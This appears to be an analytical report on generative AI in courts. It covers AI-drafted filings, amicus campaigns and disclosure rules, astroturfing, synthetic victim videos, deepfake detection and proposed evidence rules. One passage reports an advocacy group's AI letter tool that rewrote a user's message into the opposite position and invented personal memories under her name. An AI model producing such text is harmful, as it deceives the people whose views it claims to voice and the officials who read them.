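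Older research suggests that overload can change decisions in unrelated cases. Bert Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) studied two federal appeals courts that received a surge of immigration appeals. The courts became less likely to overturn lower courts' rulings in ordinary civil cases, perhaps because agreeing with a ruling takes less work than explaining why it is wrong. If AI-assisted filings have a similar effect, which nobody has yet tested, litigants who never used AI may also lose out.

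Judges are increasingly impatient with long filings, whoever writes them. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, told a self-represented litigant that people cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court", Law360 Pulse reports. In September 2026, three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer's AI-generated "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). A litigant who files one good argument among thirty bad ones may therefore lose on the good one too.

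### People with valid claims

Many of the new plaintiffs may have good reason to sue. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, believed that four universities had rejected his son for being Asian American. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none took the case. Zhong and his son then used AI to draft their complaints, and in one suit they partly defeated the university's motion to dismiss. They may still lose, but a judge will now consider claims that none of them would bring. The Vermont immigrants also had real applications that the government had delayed.

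Cohen-Sasson calls this "access to drafting" and distinguishes it from access to a remedy. He found that 79 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the other complaints, so habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. Being heard can matter to people even when they lose. If the number of cases doubles and the success rate stays the same, twice as many people win or settle.

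AI can also cause a good claim to fail. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped her write. The court struck most of them and dismissed her case. Tyminski believed she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy says AI may both open the courts to more people and make everyone wait longer. The delay would most hurt people with urgent claims, including those who filed with AI's help.

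### Other countries

There is little evidence from outside the United States. British lawyers have described a surge of long, highly detailed claims in employment tribunals, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Their accounts are plausible but based on impressions rather than a count of claims.

Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in the year to June 2026, up from 477 the year before (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026)). American politics cannot explain this 80 per cent rise, which makes a shared cause such as AI more likely. But the court's figures do not link the increase to AI, and a single year's change could have local causes. In Canada, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned in October 2026 that courts "cannot provide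 an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

### Suing the chatbot's maker

Some defendants want AI companies to bear part of the cost. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer also accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, Strom reports. These allegations could be difficult to prove, because the insurer would probably have to show that the chatbot's answers led to the new filings and that her unhappiness with the settlement would not have led her back to court anyway.

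New York legislators have considered a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of chatbots that do. Either approach would give AI companies a reason to discourage hopeless lawsuits. But a company that cannot tell hopeless claims from sound ones might refuse to help with any, which would leave people like Zhong without the drafting help that got them into court.

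## Can amicus briefs and apparent public support be manufactured to influence a case?

People who are not parties to a lawsuit can lawfully try to inform or influence the court by filing a written argument called an amicus brief. Others work less directly, by organising letters that suggest wide public support or by recruiting people to bring claims. Making such a campaign look like independent support from many people is called astroturfing.

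Suppose the injured woman wins at trial and the heater manufacturer appeals, arguing that it isn't liable because its heater met a federal safety standard. The ruling could affect every product that meets the standard, so retailers, insurers, engineers and burns charities may want to be heard.

### Who may file an amicus brief

The Second Circuit's *FRAP 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* sets out the rule for federal appeals courts. Federal and state governments may file an amicus brief without permission, but everyone else needs the consent of all parties or the permission of the court. The brief may be up to half as long as a party's main brief and is due within seven days after the main brief it supports is filed.

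The U.S. Supreme Court accepts amicus briefs without consent or permission in cases it has agreed to hear, but only a lawyer admitted to practise before it may file one, according to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 37*. Lawyers qualify after three years in practice if they find two sponsors and pay a fee, and more than 262,000 had done so by 2006. The Court can therefore hold a named lawyer responsible for each brief, but the requirement does little to limit how many are filed.

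In the appeals courts, an amicus must state who it is, what interest it has in the case and what authority it has to file. It does not have to prove that it has members or expertise, or that it existed before the case began. England and Wales are stricter in judicial review, where people challenge government decisions. Outsiders there need the court's permission to intervene and may have to pay the costs they cause if their contribution doesn't help.

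### Do the briefs change decisions?

The U.S. Supreme Court received 781 amicus briefs in its 2014–15 term, nearly twice as many as in 1995, as Larsen and Devins (2016) report in *The Amicus Machine*. Ninety-eight per cent of its cases attracted at least one. The justices cited amicus briefs in 55 per cent of their signed opinions that term, but a judge can cite a brief to support a conclusion already reached. Larsen and Devins acknowledged on SCOTUSblog that nobody can be sure the briefs change outcomes.

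Filing many amicus briefs may achieve little by itself. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000), Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill studied fifty years of decisions and found that having one or two supporting briefs could be associated with a higher success rate when the other side had none, but a larger advantage was not. Strong cases may attract more briefs, so even this association might not be caused by the briefs.

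Extra briefs can still do harm. Larsen and Devins cite a survey of Supreme Court law clerks which suggests that clerks are more likely to overlook valuable briefs when many arrive. A side that filed dozens of mediocre briefs might therefore persuade nobody but make clerks more likely to miss its opponent's best brief.

A single brief can matter if it supplies a fact the judges want. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), Larsen examined cases in which justices cited an amicus for general factual claims. The justices often treated the amicus itself as the authority instead of citing the source behind its claim. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), for example, the Court cited an industry brief for the claim that more than 88 per cent of American companies check their employees' backgrounds. Solimine's *Retooling the Amicus Machine* describes an abortion case in which the majority cited at least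 five amicus briefs.

Claims like these aren't tested the way evidence is at trial. If an engineer had testified that a cheap switch would have prevented the heater fire, the manufacturer's lawyers could have questioned her under oath. An amicus can make the same claim on appeal, after the trial record has closed, and no one will question its author under oath. Larsen warned that the internet had made factual claims easy to find and easy to manufacture. Language models make them even easier to manufacture, and the most persuasive models in the political experiments also made more errors.

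### How lawyers coordinate a campaign

Larsen and Devins interviewed 26 Supreme Court specialists and found that lawyers for the parties often plan the amicus briefs in a major case, even though the briefs can look like a spontaneous response from concerned groups.

A party's lawyers first decide which arguments and facts would help the judges but fit poorly in their own brief. One member of the team, known as the "amicus wrangler", then recruits people and organisations to make those points, sometimes at a meeting of potential supporters. Above the Law's *The Benefits of Being Wrangled* (2016) explains that public interest groups like to sign amicus briefs and that elite lawyers take advantage of this.

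An "amicus whisperer" coordinates the content of the briefs. In the heater appeal, retailers might write about prices, former regulators about the safety standard, and engineers about the switch. The team also tries to pair each group with a lawyer the justices trust. Larsen described the task as matching a message, a messenger and a lawyer (Today's General Counsel, *“The Amicus Machine” Lobbies Supreme Court*, 2016).

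The name of the lawyer on a brief can matter a great deal. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a case about race in university admissions, retired military leaders filed a brief defending affirmative action. At the hearing, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor seems to have called it the "Carter Phillips brief", after a well-known advocate, although his law partner Virginia Seitz was the lead lawyer.

AI could reduce the work at every step, but each one still depends on people.

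| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What the campaign still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the arguments | Searching past opinions and the trial record | Lawyers who know what to leave out of the main brief |
| Recruit signatories | Finding suitable groups and writing each a tailored invitation | A real person or organisation that agrees to sign |
| Divide the arguments | Comparing drafts and removing overlap | Cooperation between the groups' lawyers |
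| Write the briefs | Drafting and collecting studies | A lawyer who checks the brief and answers for it |
| Get the judges' attention | Writing clear summaries | A name the judges already trust |

A campaigner who invented an organisation would need a lawyer willing to risk their career by vouching for it. Setting up a real organisation with three directors and no members is much safer, because nobody has to lie about whether it exists. AI can produce a website, a newsletter and a series of policy reports within days to make such a group look established.

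Larsen and Devins defend coordinated amicus campaigns. Specialists who repeatedly appear before the Court have reputations to protect, so they have a reason to keep unreliable claims out of their briefs. Larsen and Devins admit that this system is "clubby" and favours people who can afford the best advocates. Cheap drafting could open it to small charities. But if hundreds of unfamiliar lawyers began filing, the justices might rely even more on names they know, and the charities would gain little.

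Larsen and Devins described this system six years before ChatGPT's release, so their evidence concerns campaigns that people ran by hand. An AI-written campaign would be hard to recognise from its briefs, because the disclosure rules require filers to say who wrote and paid for a brief, but not what software the writers used.

### What amici must disclose

Rule 37.6 in the Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026) requires an amicus brief to state, in a footnote on the first page of its text, whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and whether a party or its lawyer helped pay for it. The footnote must also name anyone else who paid, except the amicus, its members and its lawyers. The Court introduced the disclosure requirement in 1997 and amended the rule in 2007. According to a leading treatise on the Court's practice, the requirement arose because justices believed some parties had been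 secretly writing or financing briefs that supported them.

Rule 29 requires almost the same disclosure in the federal appeals courts. Both rules leave gaps that matter in the heater appeal. If the manufacturer gave a trade association $50,000 for a brief, the association would have to disclose it. If the manufacturer paid the same sum as ordinary membership dues, the association could fund the brief from its general budget and disclose nothing. A rival heater company that belonged to the association could also pay for the brief without being named. And the manufacturer's lawyers could suggest the topic and recruit the association without disclosure, as long as they wrote none of the brief.

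Massachusetts also requires an amicus to disclose whether its lawyer represents a party in similar proceedings or represented one earlier in the same case, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Party Funded Amicus Briefs in Massachusetts*. But even Massachusetts does not require anyone to disclose that they coordinated arguments or shared drafts.

Federal rule-makers have spent years trying to strengthen Rule 29. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who pressed for a change, has argued that apparently independent groups often share anonymous donors. One proposal would have made private groups ask the court's permission to file even when the parties consented. The committee dropped it after a public consultation that drew more than 400 letters, according to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025). Another proposal would have required disclosure when a party supplied at least a quarter of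 a group's annual revenue. The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule* reports that the committee voted it down in April 2025.

The version of the amicus rule change that reached the Supreme Court in September 2025 would still have required a group to name any member who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 towards a brief. The aim was to stop people joining a group only to work on a brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judicial Panel Trims Amicus Rule Change After Privacy Worries*. Senior members of the Judicial Conference raised privacy concerns, and rule-makers withdrew the whole package in March 2026. In April the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026) voted 5–1, with one abstention, to remove the new-member requirement.

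The objection rests on freedom of association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because exposure could bring reprisals and deter people from joining. The Court applied similar reasoning in 2021 to California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. Supporters of an unpopular cause might likewise decline to fund a brief if the court would publish their names. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Opposes Proposed Amendments To Federal Rule Of Appellate Procedure 29* (2024) called the original proposal "constitutionally suspect", and NetChoice's *Coalition Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29* raised a similar First Amendment objection.

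Supporters of disclosure can answer that filing an amicus brief is voluntary, and that judges need to know who is trying to influence them to weigh the argument and avoid conflicts of interest. The dropped clause also covered only money meant for a particular brief, so it would not have required groups to disclose their whole membership list. But the committee was unsure how common the evasion was, which made the burden on genuine members hard to justify.

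The revised amendments would still require an amicus to disclose that a party owns or controls it. If the amicus failed to disclose a party's involvement, the party would have to. The committee listed no change to the clause requiring any amicus less than a year old to give its creation date. That clause would alert judges to a group set up for the case, but wouldn't name its members.

The amicus amendments are not in force. The rules committee that oversees the advisory panels approved the revised text unanimously on 3 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). U.S. Courts' *Sen. Whitehouse and Rep. Johnson (23-AP-K)* lists the Judicial Conference as the next step. The only appellate rule change the Supreme Court (2026) ordered for 1 December 2026 concerned a form for people who cannot afford court fees. On the usual timetable,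 the amicus amendments could not take effect before December 2027.

They would also do little to limit the volume of amicus briefs. The proposed rule discourages briefs that only repeat what the parties have already raised, but the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) moved a warning about amicus briefs that repeat one another from the rule to its explanatory note.

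### Fake comments to government agencies

Government agencies have more experience of manufactured support than courts, because American law requires many of them to invite public comments before they make a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

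Fake comments came from both sides, and producing them did not require a language model. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments. It paid marketing firms to find supporters, but several of them attached the names of real people who had never agreed to take part. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about this. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million comments under invented names.

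The Contrarian, an American opinion site, later published a claim that the broadband campaign "worked" because it gave the FCC's chairman political cover. But he had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and comments are not votes, so the repeal is weak evidence that the comments changed anyone's mind.

Many of the 2017 comments used the same few templates, which helped investigators group them. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, showed in 2019 that a language model could avoid this repetition. He used one to write 1,001 differently worded comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments received. People he later asked to distinguish them from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

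### A letter that reversed its sender's opinion

In 2026 a group used AI-written letters to pressure one side of a lawsuit. California and other states sued on 13 July to stop the film studio Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery, according to the International Documentary Association's *IDA Statement on Open Letter Opposing the Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026). In August a new organisation, Neighbors for Strong Communities, texted Californians to warn that Paramount might leave the state and take thousands of jobs with it, and asked them to write to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

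Rachel Antell, a film archivist who opposes the merger, tried the group's website. She wrote in The Contrarian that she typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the deal, and the software produced a letter under her name urging him to "drop your opposition" to the merger. The letter also described a time when she had struggled to find work, which she had never mentioned. The site gave her the letter as a draft to review and did not send it, so a careful user would have caught the reversal, but someone in a hurry might have missed it.

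The group's spokesman, Tanner Kelly, replied that Antell had knowingly given a contrary answer to an advocacy campaign. The Contrarian reported in a follow-up that he admitted she had found something that "should not have happened" and told her the group had strengthened its safeguards. By then the letter-writing tool no longer worked. Nobody outside the group knows how many other letters contained invented memories.

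Nobody has shown who paid for the campaign either. The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) reports that the group, incorporated in June, does not name its donors. Kelly denied that it was astroturfing and said it operated independently of Paramount. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the messages, and Paramount did not comment.

Bonta had already sued, and the trial is due in March 2027, according to Free Press' *Block the Merger Coalition Urges State AGs to Hold Strong* (2026). He was not holding a public consultation, and a judge would give no weight to letters about jobs from people who are not witnesses. But an elected official can settle a case for political reasons, so the campaign aimed at the person who could end the lawsuit before a judge decided it. There is no sign that the letters changed Bonta's position.

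### Are courts easier or harder to deceive than agencies?

Courts are better protected than agencies against mass submissions. An agency's web form accepts comments from anyone, and the agency must respond to the important points they raise. A court hears from a limited number of named people, mostly through lawyers it can punish, and it can ignore an amicus brief. The number of people who support a legal argument also has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

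A single misleading document may be more dangerous in a court than in an agency. Agencies employ economists and engineers who can check a technical claim, whereas an appeals judge usually has only a few law clerks. The opponent also has limited room to reply. Each amicus brief can be half as long as a party's main brief, so ten of them on one side could contain five times as many words as the opponent's main brief. If the judges adopt a false claim, other courts may repeat it for years.

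Many American states elect their judges, who may pay more attention to apparent public opinion than judges with life tenure do. Fake accounts like those reported around trials could influence elected judges without anyone filing anything with the court.

### Recruited and invented claimants

Organisers can also manufacture plaintiffs. Thousands of claims can push a company to settle even if many are false, because it cannot afford to investigate each one.

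In 2005 Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease that workers get from breathing silica dust. Lawyers had found many of the claimants through mass screenings, and a handful of doctors had made nearly all the diagnoses. Thousands of the claimants had earlier sought compensation for asbestos disease, although one person rarely has both. Jack concluded that the diagnoses were "manufactured for money".

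After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Texas lawyer Mikal Watts said he represented more than 40,000 people who had lost income from fishing. Many of the people he named had never hired him, and some of those were dead. A jury acquitted Watts of fraud in 2016 but convicted people who had supplied the names. In 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported that recruiters had paid several people to join the sexual abuse cases that Los Angeles County had agreed to settle for $4 billion. Some said the recruiters had told them to make up their claims.

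The silica and BP cases predate modern chatbots, and the Los Angeles reporting described cash payments, not AI. AI could write a different, detailed story for each claimant, so that copied wording would no longer reveal false claims. It is less useful when the claimant must also supply medical records or payslips, or answer questions under oath. Consumer settlements that pay small sums to anyone who fills in an online form are easier targets, and simple programs can already submit those forms without a language model.

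### Hidden funders

An outsider can also pay for someone else's lawsuit. In 2016 the wrestler Hulk Hogan won $140 million from the website Gawker, which had published part of a sex tape of him. The public learned only after the verdict that the billionaire Peter Thiel, whom Gawker had outed as gay, had paid for the case. Gawker went bankrupt. Hogan had a real grievance, and the jury heard his evidence in the ordinary way. But Gawker had negotiated without knowing that Hogan's backer cared more about damaging the company than about a profitable settlement.

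In patent cases, even the claimant can be a front. In 2022, Judge Colm Connolly of Delaware's federal court began requiring parties to disclose outside funders, then questioned the owners of several small companies that had sued over patents. One owner, who ran a food truck in Texas, knew little about the lawsuits filed in his company's name. A consulting firm had arranged for him to hold the patent in return for a small share of any proceeds.

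Neither case involved AI. But cheaper drafting could let the same money support more lawsuits, and a funder with many small claims would have more use for front companies. Disclosure requirements vary between American courts, and the federal judiciary began studying a national rule in 2024.

### Letters to the judge before sentencing

Judges accept personal appeals before sentencing, and letters from a defendant's family, friends and colleagues are normal. Federal law does not limit the information about a defendant's background and character that a judge may consider. The defence usually collects and files the letters, which lets the prosecution read and answer them. The writers do not swear that their letters are true, and lawyers rarely question the writers.

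More than 130 people wrote letters in support of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, before her sentencing in November 2022. The letters predate ChatGPT. Holmes received more than 11 years in prison, and nobody can tell from one case whether the letters shortened her sentence.

A supporter who asks a chatbot to improve a clumsy but truthful letter does nothing wrong. The problem is when one organiser generates fifty letters in different voices and asks acquaintances to sign them. Judges value these letters partly because someone who knows the defendant took the time to write, and a generated letter can imitate both the knowledge and the effort. As with the letter written for Antell, a real person would be signing an account of memories that might be invented.

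Strangers may also write to the judge directly, as thousands did to the Fourth Circuit in 2017. The judge can pass such letters to both sides, but someone still has to check that the writers exist and meant what they signed. If a prosecutor spent ten minutes telephoning each writer, ten letters would take under two hours to check, but a thousand would take about four working weeks.

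## What happens when synthetic video or voice is put before a court?

Families can also use synthetic video to appeal to a judge. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation. At Horcasitas's sentencing in Arizona in May 2025, an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court by video. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had created the likeness and written its words. The judge praised the video and sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence because the judge had relied on the video.

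### The Pelkey video

A victim impact statement tells the court how a crime has affected the victim or the victim's family. Arizona lets victims give one in any digital format, according to Copper Courier. The Akron Legal News reports that prosecutors said they had not known what the family planned, and that the family's lawyers maintained state law did not require them to disclose it in advance. Even the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, hesitated when Wales told her about the video the night before the hearing, and she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025).

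Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the appeal court's opinion at length. In the video, an AI likeness of Pelkey, the victim, first said that it was a "version" of him "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice. It spoke of forgiveness, asked for no particular sentence, and told the court that the video was "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been.

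Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI" and felt it was genuine. He thought Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character that friends and relatives had described that day. He also said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", as though Pelkey had spoken. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, and Lang imposed the longest manslaughter term available to him.

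Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* adds that the term ran alongside a sentence of more than two years for endangerment. Prosecutors wanted Horcasitas to serve the two consecutively, so his total sentence was shorter than they requested. This makes the video's effect hard to judge, because a message of forgiveness might shorten a sentence, but a lifelike victim can also make the loss feel greater.

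### Why the disclaimer was not enough

Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so the appeal judges could intervene only for fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. They accepted the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included but found the synthetic part too unreliable to use at sentencing (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*).

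The state had argued that the script was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It was also consistent with a statement Pelkey wrote, which his brother read to the court. According to Mealey's report *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family added that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos at such hearings. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, replied that the video did not disclose who wrote the words.

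The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose* (2013). According to Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, those photographs had come close to being too prejudicial, but they recorded something that had happened, whereas the AI video showed "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

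The ruling depended on who appeared to be speaking. If Wales had told Lang that her brother would have forgiven his killer, Lang could have weighed this as a grieving sister's belief. The likeness presented it as Pelkey's own view, which the judges wrote "erases the interpretive distance" between Wales's belief and Pelkey's. The video opened with a disclaimer that a computer had produced the face and voice, but the likeness then said that Lang was seeing the true Pelkey. In the judges' view, "no disclaimer could cure that error".

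Lang's remarks support this reasoning, because he knew he was watching AI and still credited Pelkey with the forgiveness. The finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is weaker. The judges acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, and Lang might have imposed the same term if Wales had read the script aloud.

Wales is prepared to do that at the new hearing before the same judge, Lang, who will then have to set aside a video he has already seen and admired. That may be difficult, since federal judges in an earlier experiment were influenced by a defendant's character even though it was legally irrelevant.

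### Should families choose how they speak?

Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with that. She said victims' families have about two hours to convey a whole life to somebody who never met the person, and should have every opportunity to do it. She stressed that no jury had seen the video, which she made only after the guilty verdict.

Relatives at sentencing hearings already cry, show home videos and read letters aloud, and nobody expects them to be neutral. Some people cannot speak well in public, and AI could help them as it helps litigants who write badly. Wales had struggled to find her own words before she thought of letting her brother speak, and she said making the video helped her heal.

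A defendant cannot question a dead man about what he would have said, and Reller complained that her client had no meaningful chance to rebut the video. A judge who accepted this video would also find it hard to refuse one with a less generous script. If another relative had made a video in which Christopher Pelkey's likeness demanded the maximum sentence, Lang would have had no way to tell which of the two was closer to the truth. The ruling still lets families show real recordings and say, in their own voices, what they believe the victim would have wanted.

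### A fake witness and an invented advocate

The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, submitted a synthetic video as the genuine testimony of a real witness, whereas Wales had told the judge in her case that she was showing him AI. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was monotone and disjointed, that her face was fuzzy, and that she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds. The same woman appeared in an authentic exhibit. Kolakowski dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs objected that she had suspected AI without proving it, but she refused to reconsider in November.

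Kolakowski could see the flaws herself, but a more convincing fake might have reached a jury unless the other side had found the witness and asked whether she made the recording.

Another litigant fabricated no evidence but caused trouble by concealing his use of AI. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to play a video of his argument to a New York appeals court. The judges expected to see Dewald, who was in his seventies, but a much younger man appeared and began to address them. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was his lawyer. When Dewald answered that he had generated the man, she had the video stopped and told him she did not appreciate being misled. He later apologised and said he had hoped an avatar would present his case more clearly than he could.

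The argument was Dewald's own, and his opponent could have answered it, so the harm was much smaller than in *Mendones*. If he had told the court beforehand, the judges could have considered whether he needed help speaking and whether a synthetic voice would be enough without an invented face.

### How well do people detect fakes?

Kolakowski did better than most people do in experiments. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants and found that people correctly told real from synthetic material about 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For video alone, the figure was 57 per cent.

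Cloned voices are a particular problem for courts, because a witness can authenticate a recording by recognising the speaker. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people judged an AI clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. These listeners did not know the speakers, so a wife or a colleague might do better. But someone who expects to hear a familiar voice may listen less critically.

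Models have improved since most of these experiments. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told a meeting of federal rule-makers in October 2026 that people can't distinguish recent synthetic media from authentic material. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the same meeting that she did not expect a scientific method of detecting AI images to exist in the future. Both speakers know the technology well because their companies make such media, but the companies also promote labelling systems as the alternative to detection.

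Telling people that a video is fake does not fully remove its influence. In 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky reported three experiments, each with 175 to 275 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many people still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning. This resembles what happened in Lang's courtroom, though the participants were not judges and had no trial evidence to weigh against the video. A judge who lets jurors see a disputed recording and later tells them to ignore it should expect some of its effect to remain.

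A fake can also change what an honest witness says. In a 2010 experiment by Kimberley Wade and colleagues, participants did a gambling task beside another person, whom the researchers later accused of cheating. When first asked, nearly 40 per cent of participants who saw a doctored video of the supposed cheating signed a statement that they had witnessed it, compared with about 10 per cent of those who were only told that a video existed. Witnesses like these could sincerely vouch for a forged recording in court.

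### When real evidence is called fake

Once jurors know how good fakes have become, a party can try to discredit a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Tesla's lawyers tried a version of the argument in a California lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose car crashed while on Autopilot. His family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on Autopilot's safety. The lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that famous people like him were often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said, and she tentatively ordered Musk to testify. At least two people on trial over the January 2021 attack on the U.S.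 Capitol also suggested that videos of them might be fake, and both lost.

Political experiments give some reassurance about video. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how more than 15,000 Americans responded when politicians falsely dismissed scandals as misinformation. The denials helped the politicians when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. They collected the responses between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

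Suspicion of genuine recordings could become a bigger problem than undetected fakes because there are more genuine recordings. In a 2025 experiment led by Nadine Lavan, listeners judged 58 per cent of cloned voices and 62 per cent of real ones to be human. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recordings in court are clones (an invented figure). Jurors who performed like these listeners would suspect about eight of the clones, but also about 372 of the 980 genuine recordings. Real jurors would know where a recording came from and would probably be less suspicious, but the example shows why simply telling them to watch for deepfakes could do harm.

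### Three rules for evidence that may involve AI

American federal courts have one general rule on authenticity, and their rule-makers have considered two additions.

| Rule | What it covers | What the party offering the item must show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | Any item of evidence | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | In force |
| Proposed 707 | Acknowledged AI analysis offered without an expert | That the analysis is reliable | Published for comment in 2025, then redrafted, not adopted |
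| Draft 901(c) | An item that the opponent has some evidence is an AI fake | That it is more likely than not genuine | Not published for comment, not adopted |

Neither addition would have helped Horcasitas. The federal rules do not govern Arizona's courts, and even in federal court the usual evidence rules do not apply at sentencing.

### Rule 707 and AI that nobody hides

Proposed Rule 707 concerns reliability, so it can apply even if the user of the AI has deceived no one. Suppose the space heater manufacturer uses AI software to analyse photographs of the burned room, and the output indicates that the fire began at a wall socket. If a fire expert relied on that result, Rule 702 would let the judge examine whether the method was sound. But the company might instead call an employee who ran the software and could not explain how it worked. Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory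 Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness.

The version published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

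Critics also disagreed about whether the rule would keep out bad evidence or let more of it in. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that it would let in more unreliable testimony, because a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert implies that an expert is unnecessary. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her answer is persuasive for courts that now admit such evidence with little scrutiny, but WLF's concern is stronger for courts that already require an expert.

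Others questioned the need for a rule. In testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing, one witness said he or she had searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because some of that evidence, such as facial recognition, does not involve generative AI.

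On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee declined to advance the rule and redrafted it. The redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires reasonable notice to the other side, and would "ordinarily" require an expert, though it allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The new version answers WLF's objection fairly well. But it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which could still include much ordinary forecasting software.

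### Rule 901(c) and suspected deepfakes

Suppose the injured woman offers a recording of a phone call in which the manufacturer's engineer admits the fault. Under Rule 901, she can usually get it into evidence by testifying that she recorded the call and knows his voice. The company can tell the jury that the recording is fake, but the jury will already have heard it.

Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). First, the company would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the recording. It might show that the file's timestamp falls during a flight the engineer took. Second, the woman would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely genuine than not. Under the draft's explanatory note, her own testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. If she succeeded,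 the company could still challenge the recording before the jury.

The first step protects genuine evidence from baseless accusations. Many judges already seem to require something similar. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from a 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, that merely calling evidence a "deepfake" is not enough to challenge it successfully in most federal courtrooms.

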